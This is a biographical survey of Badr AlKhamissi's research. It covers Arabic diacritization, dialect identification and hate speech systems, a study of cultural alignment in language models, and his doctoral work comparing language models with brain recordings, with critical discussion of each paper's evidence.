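# Badr AlKhamissi: a research career from Arabic language processing to brain-inspired language models

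## Education, career and work on Arabic text

Badr AlKhamissi is an Egyptian computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He is a doctoral student at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. His early papers describe software for Arabic text. Later papers present a hate speech detector and a study of how closely language models' answers match those of Egyptian and American survey respondents. His doctoral research compares language models with the human brain.

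AlKhamissi grew up in Cairo. In *Egyptians in AI Research*, an essay published on his website in early 2023, he wrote that his first undergraduate year was more than eight years earlier, which puts it around 2014. *Deep Diacritization* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Gabr, 2020) lists his affiliation as the American University in Cairo. Muhammad ElNokrashy and Mohamed Gabr, both then at Microsoft in Egypt, are his regular co-authors on Arabic. ElNokrashy's CV (2025) lists a computer science degree from the same university, from 2014 to 2018, and links the thesis to code on AlKhamissi's GitHub account, so the two probably studied together.

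By March 2021 AlKhamissi was publishing as an independent researcher. In 2022 he and Mona Diab entered a competition on Arabic hate speech under the name of Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, according to *Badr Alkhamissi*, his author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing. By October 2023 he was at EPFL, where the EPFL AI Center's *Our Fellows & Researchers* page lists Antoine Bosselut and Martin Schrimpf as his hosts. He stayed involved in Arabic language processing after the move, and in 2024 he was one of 17 editors of the proceedings of the Second Arabic Natural Language Processing Conference.

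Most of this work uses language models, which are neural networks (large sets of adjustable numbers arranged in layers) trained to predict the next or a missing piece of text. A model is first pretrained on a huge body of general text, which needs no labels because the right answers are already in the text. It is then fine-tuned for a particular purpose on a much smaller dataset, such as tweets labeled with a country.

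### Restoring the missing vowels

Arabic script has letters for consonants and long vowels. Small marks above or below the letters, called diacritics, show short vowels and doubled consonants, but most writers leave them out except in religious texts, poetry and schoolbooks. Without them, the letters k-t-b can stand for *kataba*, "he wrote", or *kutub*, "books". AlKhamissi and colleagues give the much more ambiguous example of ʿ-l-m, which can mean "he knew", "he taught", "knowledge" or "flag". One analysis program produces at least 13 forms for it. Practised readers infer the right word from context, but a program that reads text aloud needs a way to determine the missing vowels.

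Many earlier neural systems treated a sentence as one long string of letters. They used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time because each step uses a memory carried forward from the last. AlKhamissi and colleagues split the job between two recurrent networks. A word-level network runs over the sentence in both directions and gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects the word and its neighbours. A character-level network then runs over the letters of each word, with that word's vector attached to every letter. This second network doesn't need to finish one word before starting the next, so the computer can process all the words in parallel. For 20 words of up to 13 letters, this cuts the longest chain of steps from 260 to about 33.

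The vowel on a noun's last letter is hard to predict because it usually marks grammatical case, which may depend on a word some distance away. An attention module addresses this by combining each letter with information from the other words in the sentence, giving some words more weight than others. It computes a vector *q* from the letter and vectors *k* and *v* from each of the other words. A word's weight is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in *k*, and the module combines the letter with the weighted sum of the *v* vectors. A final classifier picks one of 15 options for the letter: the valid combinations of marks, or no mark.

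The shares also partly show what the network learned. In some sentences, a word after "and" drew most heavily on the word before "and", whose case it takes in Arabic grammar. In others, the network gave the weight to the wrong preposition, and the team conceded that not every sentence showed a readable pattern.

They tested the system on Tashkeela, a collection drawn mostly from classical Islamic books. The best version got 5.34% of words wrong, where a single wrong mark spoils the word. The previous best was 7.69%, so the error fell by 2.35 percentage points, or 30.56% in relative terms. The paper's own comparisons make it possible to split that gain up:

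| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Previous best | 7.69% |
| One-level network over letters, with the new training methods | 6.39% |
| Two levels, no attention | 5.80% |
| Two levels with attention | 5.53% |
| The same, with each letter's predicted marks fed into the next prediction | 5.34% |

The one-level network had already achieved more than half of the improvement. It used two techniques from the project: blanking out a fifth of the words during training, and processing overlapping stretches of a sentence and taking the most common answer. The two-level network also added word vectors already trained on web text, so not all of the remaining gain comes from the architecture. The evidence for the two-level design is stronger on speed. Without attention, the two-level network processed 34,996 words a second on one graphics card, compared with 2,466 for the one-level network.

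Some of the remaining errors were correct answers counted as wrong, because the scoring accepted only the marks in the reference text. The word *ilā*, "to", for example, appears in Tashkeela with several different sets of marks, all of them correct. AlKhamissi and colleagues called for a cleaner test set.

### Placing a tweet on the map

Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and meet it in news and law, but at home and on their phones they use regional dialects, which have no fixed spelling. In 2021 AlKhamissi, Gabr, ElNokrashy and Khaled Essam entered Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification (NADI), a competition on telling these varieties apart. According to the organisers' report, *NADI 2021* (Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 53 teams registered and eight of them submitted entries for the country-level dialect task.

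The competition had four subtasks. Systems had to identify either the country (out of 21) or the province (out of 100) a tweet came from, with separate subtasks for standard Arabic and dialect. Each kind of text had 21,000 tweets for training, 5,000 for tuning the system and 5,000 for the final test.

*Adapting MARBERT for Improved Arabic Dialect Identification* (AlKhamissi, Gabr and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's entry, which starts from MARBERT, a language model that other researchers had pretrained on a billion Arabic tweets. The team's adaptations included fine-tuning the whole model and, in another version, leaving its parameters unchanged and training only small extra layers, called adapters, between the existing ones. The team also changed which layers the classifier uses. A classifier normally uses the output of only the last of the model's 12 layers, but the team's "vertical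 attention" combines the outputs of all 12 in learned proportions. This raised the score of the fully fine-tuned model and slightly lowered that of the adapter version. ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab returned to the idea of combining layers in a 2024 paper.

The final system was an ensemble of four variants. For each tweet, it multiplied the probabilities that the four variants gave each country and chose the country with the highest product. For dialect tweets at country level, it reached an F1 score of 34.03% on the development data, compared with 26.40% for plain MARBERT.

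The team's system named the right country for about half of the tweets, but it scored only 34%, largely because of the measure used. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of tweets assigned to a country that came from there) with recall *R* (the share of tweets from a country that the system assigned to it), as 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*). The team computed F1 for each country and took the plain average, so Somalia, with 172 training tweets, counted as much as Egypt, with 4,283. A system that always answered "Egypt" would be right for about one tweet in five but would have an average F1 below 2%.

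The tweets were also hard to classify. Many short phrases are common to all the dialects, and the system mostly confused neighbouring countries such as Tunisia and Libya, or Qatar and Bahrain. It did better on longer tweets. Some of these cases may have no single right answer, since the same phrase can be used in both Qatar and Bahrain. By *NADI 2024* (2024), the fifth round, the organisers had changed the task so that a text could have several dialect labels.

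The 34.03% does flatter the system somewhat. The team had used the development data to tune its settings and choose the ensemble. On the test data the score was 32.26%, and the lead over plain MARBERT shrank from 7.63 points to 3.12. The test scores for all four subtasks were:

| Kind of text | Country (21) | Province (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 22.38% | 6.43% |
| Dialect | 32.26% | 8.60% |

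AlKhamissi and colleagues reported the best results to date on all four, but gave an earlier score for comparison only in the contest's two dialect rows.

### From definitions to words

In 2023 the same circle won a competition on reverse dictionaries, which help people find a word they can't recall by searching for its meaning. *Rosetta Stone at the Arabic Reverse Dictionary Shared Task* (ElBakry, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry. AlKhamissi and Ahmed ElBakry contributed equally to it, and Gabr was the fourth member of the team. The system had to turn a definition into the vector of the right Arabic word, which a dictionary program could match against the vectors of known words. The team fine-tuned four Arabic language models on the task and found that averaging the outputs of two of them worked best.

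The competition also had a part in which the definitions were in English. The team first tried to learn a mapping from English word vectors to Arabic ones, but only 4,355 word pairs were available for training. Feeding Arabic translations of the definitions into their existing models worked better. ElBakry and colleagues acknowledge that they used the Arabic translations that came with the test set. A working product would have to rely on machine translation, which could add errors, so the English result is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get.

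### Marking only what the reader needs

*Deep Diacritization* aimed to mark every letter, but skilled readers may not want that. Studies, some of which tracked eye movements, have found that they read fully marked Arabic more slowly than unmarked text. *A Context-Contrastive Inference Approach To Partial Diacritization* (ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi, 2024) therefore set out to mark only the letters where a reader is likely to need help.

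Their method runs an existing diacritization model on each word twice, once within its sentence and once alone. It marks a letter only where the two predictions differ, using the mark predicted from the sentence. For example, the model might read k-t-b alone as *kataba*, "he wrote", but as *kutub*, "books", in a sentence about a shelf. The method would then add the marks for *kutub*. A looser setting compares the model's confidence in the two cases and adds a mark when the sentence makes enough of a difference. Other researchers had compared two separate networks in a similar way in 2022, but the 2024 method needs only one model, which can be any existing diacritization model.

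The share of letters the method marks depends heavily on the model. It marked 6.5% of letters with the network from 2020 and 24.6% with a newer model built on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Both figures are within the range of human practice. Some professionally published books mark between 1.2% and 9.5% of letters, and native speakers who set out to mark a text partially mark 19% to 26%. But the newer model led to more marks largely because it was worse at isolated words, getting 25.0% of letters wrong compared with 7.1% for the older model. The method uses the model's guess without context as a stand-in for the reader's guess, so a model that is weak on isolated words leads the method to underestimate the reader. ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi say in their limitations that they do not claim people read this way.

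They also tested the idea on people. Fifteen native Arabic speakers saw 30 news sentences, each for a quarter of a second per word, and rated how well they had understood them from 1 to 5. Each sentence had an unmarked, a partly marked and a fully marked version. Each participant saw only one version of a sentence, and the versions rotated between groups. The marks were all correct, because the model determined only where they went. Full marking lowered the ratings. Partly marked sentences were rated higher than fully marked ones, and sometimes higher than unmarked ones.

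This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because only fifteen people took part, and they judged their own understanding instead of answering questions about the text. The result against full marking agrees with the earlier reading studies and is probably sound. The advantage over unmarked text, which is what newspapers print, is much less certain.

### Arabic diacritization in 2025 and 2026

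The accuracy figures from 2020 are now out of date. *Advancing Arabic Diacritization* (Mohamed and Mubarak, 2025) reports word error rates of 3.12% and 2.70% on two sets of news articles. These are not directly comparable with the 5.34% from 2020, because the texts are modern and the scoring is more forgiving, accepting any valid form of a word. This scoring deals with the kind of complaint AlKhamissi and colleagues had made about *ilā*. In Mohamed and Mubarak's newer set of articles, 7% of the words have more than one valid form.

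The 2020 design has held up better than its scores. Mohamed and Mubarak also tried transformers, but still got their best results from a recurrent network of the same general type. They also present a model that keeps any marks the user has already typed. They say earlier work often ignored this ability, though the last version in *Deep Diacritization* could take such marks as hints. *Sadeed* (2025) describes a small language model, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned text, that is competitive with large commercial models.

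Others have also taken up partial marking. According to Scimex's press release *New AI model enables native speakers and foreign learners to read undiacritized Arabic texts*, a system called SukounBERT.v2 cuts error rates by more than 55% relative to leading models, and its option for minimal marking is new to the field. The claim of novelty is hard to accept unless it refers only to the system's word list, given the 2024 paper and the work since 2017 that ElNokrashy and AlKhamissi cite.

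Dialects remain the main weakness. In *SHAMS*, Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 1,300 recorded utterances from Palestine, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. They counted wrong marks, which gives lower figures than counting wrong words. Tools made for standard Arabic still had error rates of 24% to 27%. General-purpose language models did better, with 11.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 15.0% for GPT 5.5 and 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Levanti, a specialised system, had the lowest rate at 7.8%, but its lead is probably smaller than it looks because it had also produced the first draft of the marks for 780 of the utterances, which human annotators then corrected.

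Musleh, Zhang and Darwish (2026), in *More Data, Fewer Diacritics*, found a possible way around the problem, at least for speech. They used up to 4,000 hours of recordings to train programs that read Arabic aloud. Text with diacritics generally gave better results, but with enough recordings the programs made up for much of the missing information.

### A directory of Egyptian researchers

AlKhamissi's best-known work outside the laboratory is a website. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, an elderly relative asked him whether there were any known Egyptian researchers in artificial intelligence. There were many, but AlKhamissi realised that most people in Egypt had never heard of them. In *Egyptians in AI Research* he quotes a paragraph he wrote as a first-year student, about growing up believing that nobody from his part of the world could become a leading researcher. He had found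 no role models nearby. He later attributed this to most Egyptians who succeed in the field going abroad, where students at home do not see them.

The only requirement for entry in the resulting directory was an h-index of at least 5, meaning at least five papers with at least five citations each. This is easy for an established scientist to meet but hard for a new doctoral student. AlKhamissi published the code so that others could build directories for other nationalities and fields.

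In January 2026 he expanded the site to cover all of computer science, with the help of Mohamed Dawoud, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to AlKhamissi's *Egyptian Researchers in Computer Science* (2026), the site has 262 entries, which Dawoud's page, *My Journey*, divides into 16 research areas. Part of the growth comes from the wider scope, which now includes fields such as cryptography and databases. The site also has a map of where the researchers work and statistics on how many are in universities and in industry.

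AlKhamissi was invited to give a TEDx talk about why he had made the site. In the talk, he asked people in other fields and countries to copy the idea. Soon afterwards, he heard from the makers of Moroccans in AI Research and Pakistanis in AI Research.

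## Research with Mona Diab on reasoning, hate speech and culture

Mona Diab is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, including Arabic. AlKhamissi's ACL Anthology page lists six papers they wrote together between 2022 and 2024. The first two appeared in May 2022, when both worked in Meta's Responsible AI group in Seattle. By 2024 Diab was at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh and AlKhamissi was at EPFL, but they still published together. The papers from Meta are about hate speech and reasoning, and the later ones are about culture, except for the 2024 paper with ElNokrashy on combining a model's layers. That paper's method raised scores on finding names in text by 3.68% to 9.73% when only a few training examples were available.

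### Hate speech and reasoning at Meta

In 2022, AlKhamissi and Diab entered an Arabic competition with three subtasks: deciding whether a tweet was offensive, whether it was hate speech (offensive language aimed at people for a characteristic such as religion or gender), and which of six kinds of hate speech it was. Their system, described in *Meta AI at Arabic Hate Speech 2022* (2022), uses an ensemble of models that learn all three subtasks at once, then corrects answers that are inconsistent with each other. It scored 82.7% on the hate speech subtask, compared with 80.0% for earlier work.

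As in the dialect competition, that score is an unweighted average of F1 scores, one for hate speech (11% of the tweets) and one for everything else. *Overview of OSACT5 Shared Task on Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (Mubarak, Al-Khalifa and Al-Thubaity, 2022) lists the Meta team second in all three subtasks. On hate speech, the winner scored 83.1% and Meta's reserve entry scored 83.2%, but only a team's first entry counted for the ranking.

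Large collections of labeled hate speech are hard to build, because it is rare in any random sample of posts and people often disagree about it. AlKhamissi, Ladhak and colleagues (2022), in *ToKen*, therefore tried to train a detector on as few as 16 English examples. An ordinary classifier reads a post and answers yes or no. Theirs first states whether the post is offensive, then whether it targets a group, an individual or nobody, then which group, and only then whether it is hate speech. The team also trained the model beforehand on ATOMIC, a collection of 1.33 million pieces of commonsense knowledge about everyday life. With 16 examples, the F1 scores were:

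| What the model does | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Answers yes or no | 45.31% |
| First judges offensiveness and type of target | 50.79% |
| Also names the group | 58.89% |
| Also has the commonsense training | 63.14% |

The full gain of 17.83 points is the method's best case, and most of it comes from splitting up the judgement. Commonsense training without the splitting did not help. With 32 examples, the version with the 17.83-point gain led by 8.78 points, and from 512 examples on there was little difference.

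The comparison somewhat favors the method. The dataset had no hate speech labels, so the team created them by counting a post as hate speech if it was offensive and targeted a group. The model that split up the judgement was therefore trained on the criteria used to define hate speech, with several labels per post, while the baseline had only one. The method also beat the baseline on three other datasets that came with their own hate speech labels, which is more convincing, although the lead was statistically significant on only two.

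In *OPT-R*, AlKhamissi, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested whether written explanations of the intermediate steps improve reasoning in OPT, a family of language models that Meta had released openly. They fine-tuned three sizes of OPT on reasoning problems, once with answers only and once with explanations. They then tested these and the original models on 57 new tasks with three styles of prompt, for a total of 6,156 evaluations. Explanations in the prompt's worked examples helped the original models but made no significant difference to the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on explanations brought a small average gain, but the effect varied by skill. Gains reached 20.4% for numerical reasoning and 13.9% for reasoning by analogy, while some other skills didn't improve or got worse. A related paper, *ALERT* (2022), introduced a test of ten reasoning skills and found that fine-tuning taught models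 some of them but also made the models too dependent on the wording of the prompt.

### A survey of simulated Egyptians and Americans

The *ToKen* team had noted that the social nuances behind hate speech differ between cultures. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) attempts to measure how well language models reflect such differences. Badr AlKhamissi, the first author, wrote it with Diab, ElNokrashy and Mai AlKhamissi, an anthropologist then at Princeton University. They defined cultural alignment as how closely a model's survey answers match those of people from a given culture.

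The real answers came from the World Values Survey, an international project that asks people about subjects such as politics, religion and trust. Its latest round included 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. The team chose 30 of the 259 questions, then paired Egyptians with Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which left 303 people in each country. Each person's persona consisted of these five traits and a region. In one prompt, the model has to imagine being a married, lower-middle-class man of 46 from Fayoum in Egypt, with higher education. It then has to choose a numbered answer that would convince readers that such a man had chosen it.

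The researchers gave the survey to four models. GPT-3.5, which powered early ChatGPT, was trained mostly on English text. The other three have 13 billion parameters each, so size is less likely to explain differences between them. LLaMA-2 was also trained mainly on English, AceGPT is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English, and mT0 was trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

A model's answer may change with the wording of a question, so the team used four phrasings of each question, in both English and Arabic. They sampled five answers to each phrasing and kept the most common one. This produced 181,800 answers per model for each combination of country and language.

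They scored the answers in two ways. The hard score is the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer as the real person. The soft score gives partial credit on questions whose options have an order, such as a scale from "very much" to "not at all". If the model chose option *a*, the person chose option *b* and there were *n* options, the soft score is 1 − |*a* − *b*|/(*n* − 1). On a question with four options, an answer one step off gets a hard score of 0 and a soft score of 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. If the options have no order, or the person answered "don't know", only an exact match counts.

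Before averaging, the team removed every case in which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, since those cases could not show whether a model could tell the two cultures apart.

### Closer to the Americans

The average soft score was 59.07% for the United States and 47.16% for Egypt. The hard scores were 33.78% and 27.03%. All four models had higher soft scores for the Americans, but on the hard measure AceGPT matched the Egyptians slightly more often. The soft scores by language were:

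| Model | Egypt, English prompts | Egypt, Arabic prompts | US, English prompts | US, Arabic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08% | 50.15% | 65.95% | 63.77% |
| AceGPT | 46.15% | 49.49% | 54.55% | 51.12% |
| LLaMA-2 | 47.95% | 44.67% | 63.90% | 62.29% |
| mT0 | 45.16% | 46.69% | 53.20% | 57.75% |

As the team had predicted, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT both gave answers closer to the Egyptians' when asked in Arabic and closer to the Americans' when asked in English. The prompts named the country in both languages, so the language had an effect beyond indicating where the person lived.

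LLaMA-2 was closer to the Egyptians when asked in English, which the team attributed to how little Arabic it was trained on. That seems plausible, because AceGPT, the version with more Arabic training, scored 4.82 points higher than LLaMA-2 on Egypt when asked in Arabic. The other exception was mT0, which was closer to the Americans when asked in Arabic. The team suggested that a model of limited size gets worse at each language as it covers more of them. This could explain a low score in English, but not why mT0 simulated Americans better in Arabic.

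The gain from Arabic also depends partly on excluding the identical answers. In an appendix that includes them, GPT-3.5's soft score for Egypt rises from 52.69% to 53.45%, a gain of 0.76 points instead of 3.07, though its hard score still rises by 2.75 points. mT0's small gain becomes a small loss, and only AceGPT keeps nearly all of its improvement in the soft score.

The 12-point gap between the countries also needs careful interpretation. Blind guessing would average a soft score of 58% if people's answers were spread evenly over four ordered options, so a score of 47% does not mean that a model was right about half the time. A model cannot be expected to score 100% either, because two married men of 46 from Fayoum can disagree about politics, and its answer is compared with only one of theirs. Americans may also have given answers that are easier to match, for instance near the middle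 of a scale. Some of the gap could then come from this difference in answers rather than from what the models had learned about either country. Comparing Arabic with English prompts for the same people avoids this problem.

Some of the questions were faulty. The team didn't have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write the questions from short descriptions, and native speakers corrected a machine translation into Arabic. One question was "Are you uncertain whether immigration in your country increases the crime rate?" Someone sure that it does and someone sure that it doesn't would both have to answer no. The word "uncertain" probably came from the survey's "hard to say" option.

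The models matched people of higher social class and education better than those of lower class and education, and men better than women. AlKhamissi and colleagues took this as a sign that people with little presence online are poorly represented in the training data. The class trend is reasonably well supported, but the education trend is less so, because only 7 of the 303 people in each country had a lower level of education. The pairing probably contributed to this small number, since it kept only Egyptians who had an American counterpart.

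### Anthropological prompting

The team also tried to improve the match by changing the prompt. "Anthropological prompting" gives the model a short guide based on the methods of anthropologists, who often live for long periods among the people they study. Its seven points include the difference between an insider's and an outsider's view of a culture, family and cultural background, income, personal experience, and the principle that no culture is better than another. The model then reads the persona, writes a paragraph of reasoning based on the guide, and chooses an answer.

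The team tested this on GPT-3.5 with English prompts about Egypt, using one phrasing per question. The soft score rose from 48.34% to 51.02% and the hard score from 24.43% to 28.38%. The comparison favored the ordinary prompt, because its result was the most common of five answers, while the new method's result was a single answer. Scores also became more even across social classes and education levels.

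It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the anthropology. Unlike the old prompt, the new one supplied the guide and also had the model reason before answering. A third prompt that asked for reasoning without the guide would have separated the two effects. GPT-3.5 also gained about as much from Arabic prompts in the main experiment.

### Trends, biases and what a language stands for

AlKhamissi and colleagues preferred to call the models' leanings "cultural trends" rather than "biases". They argued that "bias" suggests something harmful outside mathematics, but a model that reflects a particular population's views isn't necessarily dangerous and doesn't necessarily stereotype people. This makes sense for a model that answers like an Egyptian when asked in Arabic. It works less well for their finding that models represent poorer people less accurately, which is a shortcoming. The team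 also used "bias" themselves when they headed their section on the gap between the two countries "Anglocentric Bias in LLMs".

A more important choice was to treat a language as a stand-in for its dominant culture. The team listed several problems with this. French is spoken in Senegal as well as France, and Egyptians sometimes write online in English. The Arabic prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic rather than Egyptian dialect. The team expected the dialect to work better if a model had seen enough of it, but did not test this.

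Standard Arabic is also used in many countries. If Arabic prompts move a model's answers towards those of Egyptians, they may be moving them towards those of the Arab world in general. Egypt was the only Arabic-speaking country in the study, so the results can't distinguish a specifically Egyptian effect from a broader Arab one.

### An anthropological critique

Three of the four authors returned to the subject a year later with a much more sceptical paper. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks (standard tests) that deal with culture. Mai AlKhamissi and Yunze Xiao of Carnegie Mellon led the work, with Badr AlKhamissi and Diab as co-authors.

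They sorted the tests by whether each treats culture as a body of facts, a set of shared preferences, something people act out in particular situations, or a source of stereotypes. Most of the prominent tests use one of the first two ideas. Many anthropologists see culture as something people keep making and arguing about, which makes disagreement part of it. A test that treats the majority's answer as the correct one leaves out that disagreement.

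The paper identifies six common faults:

- taking material from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male
- treating a country as a single culture
- letting a few annotators speak for a whole group
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales
- assuming that members of a culture agree
- removing the context of a situation

Several of these criticisms apply to the 2024 study, which compares two countries, uses short survey questions and removes most of the context. The critics also object to a test that equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", and the 2024 study makes a similar assumption about language. They name anthropological prompting among several fixes that still rely on the "flawed premise" that surveys or clever prompts can capture culture.

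The 2024 study avoids some of the other faults. Its answers come from a survey of the general population rather than social media, and it compares a model with individuals instead of a national majority, so two Egyptians who disagree both count. AlKhamissi and colleagues also cite the earlier work as a good example of their main recommendation, that computer scientists and social scientists work together from the start. They would like social scientists to help lead every stage of building a test, communities to help design it, and the results to record where people disagree.

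The critique is persuasive about what surveys miss, but it offers no new test to replace them. The authors concede that comparing many populations and models would be much harder with open-ended conversations than with surveys. At least one entry in their review is odd, because they present CoCo-LM as a test of culture in context but cite a paper that describes a method for pretraining language models.

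### Tests on newer models

Researchers have continued to use surveys, with more countries and better models. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 combinations of language and country, including Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic. They first measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each model's answers to plain English questions were from people's answers in each country. They then measured how much closer the answers came in four conditions: asking in the local language without naming a country, adding that the user comes from the country, telling the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

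| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the prompt language barely affected the results for three of the models and made Qwen's worse. This weakens the idea that prompting a model in a culture's language generally makes its answers reflect that culture better. It doesn't directly contradict the 2024 result, because the 2024 prompts named Egypt in both languages, and these averages cover seven languages.

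Personas helped all four models, but prediction worked better for three of them. For GPT-5.4, prediction closed about a fifth of the gap between the model's answers and the real ones. Egypt was among the countries where prediction helped most. The 2024 study used only personas, so it may have underestimated what its models could do. The models adjusted their answers well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions, which made up a large part of the 2024 questionnaire.

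Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a smaller model built for Arabic. When asked to predict how people in the three Arab countries would answer, Jais gave answers slightly further from the real ones than before, while all four general models moved closer. Extra Arabic training had helped AceGPT in 2024, but it evidently isn't enough to make a small model predict these answers better than a much stronger general one.

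A persona that doesn't mention a country seems to leave the Western leaning in place. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five openly available models to answer ten survey questions as people in 234 occupations. They placed the answers on a map of world cultures based on real surveys. The answers given as designers and therapists were near Protestant Europe, and those given as auditors and security analysts were closer to East Asia, but most occupations stayed in a fairly narrow, Western-leaning part of the map. They compared the answers with those of whole countries' populations, so the results don't show whether real auditors differ from real designers in the same way.

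## Doctoral research comparing language models with the brain

AlKhamissi works in two laboratories at EPFL, and his main doctoral papers list the heads of both as equal supervisors. Antoine Bosselut leads the natural language processing lab, which studies how models store and reason with knowledge. According to EPFL's list of the lab's publications, Bosselut co-wrote the paper on the 2020 version of ATOMIC, the commonsense collection that the *ToKen* team later used at Meta. Martin Schrimpf leads the NeuroAI lab, which compares artificial neural networks with brains. In 2018 he and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a platform that rates models by how well they predict recorded brain activity, first for vision and later for language.

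Some of AlKhamissi's work at EPFL does not concern the brain. He co-wrote *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024), a study led by Karina Halevy of model editing, which directly alters a model's parameters to change a fact it has learned. Editing five models made them, to varying degrees, less confident about facts concerning Asian and African people. Changing a person's birthplace, citizenship or gender also damaged the models' knowledge of unrelated facts, such as the person's field of work. AlKhamissi was also among the roughly 100 contributors to the 2025 paper on Apertus, an open language model intended for use in many languages.

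### How to measure brain alignment

Most brain recordings in these studies come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The researchers mainly study the language network, a set of regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond strongly to language but not to arithmetic or music.

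Brain alignment is a measure of how well a model's internal activity predicts these recordings. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. People read or listen to sentences in a scanner, which gives a response *y* for each sentence in each voxel.
2. The researchers feed the same sentences to a language model and record the activity of its units (artificial neurons) as a vector *x*.
3. Using some of the sentences, they fit a regression that predicts *y* from *x*. It finds the weights *w* that minimise Σ(*y* − *w*·*x*)² + *λ*|*w*|², where the second term keeps the weights small so that the regression is less likely to fit noise.
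4. They use these weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation *r* between the predicted and the actual responses.

They repeat this with different sentences held out and average the results. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, for instance by testing how well the other participants' brain activity predicts one person's. Dividing *r* by the ceiling gives a normalised score. One of AlKhamissi's datasets has a ceiling of 0.56, so a raw correlation of 0.28 would be half of what is achievable.

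Scores depend heavily on which sentences are held out for testing. In one common dataset, people read passages on 24 topics. If sentences from the same passage are in both the fitting and the test data, the regression can exploit their shared context. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that holding out whole topics halved the raw scores of trained models. As a check, they also fed models random strings of text. Regression correctly gave these much lower scores than real sentences, but another popular similarity measure scored the two about the same.

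### Models trained to follow instructions

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on example tasks with written instructions, so that it learns to do what users ask. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw et al., 2023) tested whether this also makes models more similar to the brain. Khai Loong Aw led the study, and AlKhamissi and Syrielle Montariol contributed equally as second authors.

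They compared 8 ordinary models with 17 instruction-tuned versions, ranging from 77 million to 33 billion parameters. Tuning raised brain alignment by 6.2% on average. This is a relative gain, so a correlation of 0.200 would rise to about 0.212. The gain appeared in all three fMRI datasets:

| Participants | Material | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Short passages on various topics | 6.9% |
| 5 | Eight spoken stories | 8.0% |
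| 8 | A chapter of a Harry Potter book | 3.8% |

Part of the gain came from more training text. When the team fine-tuned one model on the same examples with the instructions removed, its alignment still rose, but by less. Some of the larger models gained little or nothing from tuning, possibly because their alignment was already close to the noise ceiling.

Instruction tuning did not generally make models better at predicting which words people read slowly, so a model can become more similar to the brain on one measure without becoming more similar to human behaviour on another. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared models with fMRI and eye-movement data in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* and found that making a model larger mattered more than instruction tuning.

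### Finding a model's language units

Brain alignment alone does not show which parts of a model matter for language. Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain with a localizer, a short test that compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models.

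They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". For every unit, they calculated

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/240 + *s*₂²/240),

where *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of its activity for sentences, and *m*₂ and *s*₂ are those for non-words. The units with the highest *t* are the model's language units. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units to choose from, so the top 1% consists of 1,310.

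The study covered 18 models in total, with ten in the language experiments and ten in those on reasoning and social understanding. To find out whether the language units matter, the team switched them off, which researchers call ablation, and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of random units. The tests were SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which deal mainly with grammar, and GLUE, which covers broader understanding of text. Averaging the published results for the ten models gives these scores:

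| Test | Intact model | Without 1% of units, most language-selective | Without 1% of units, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

BLiMP tests whether a model can pick the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. Even ablating only the top 0.125% of language units lowered the average over the three tests from 73.3% to 61.0%, while random ablation barely changed it. The effect varied widely between models, from a drop of less than two points for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 24 points for Gemma-2B.

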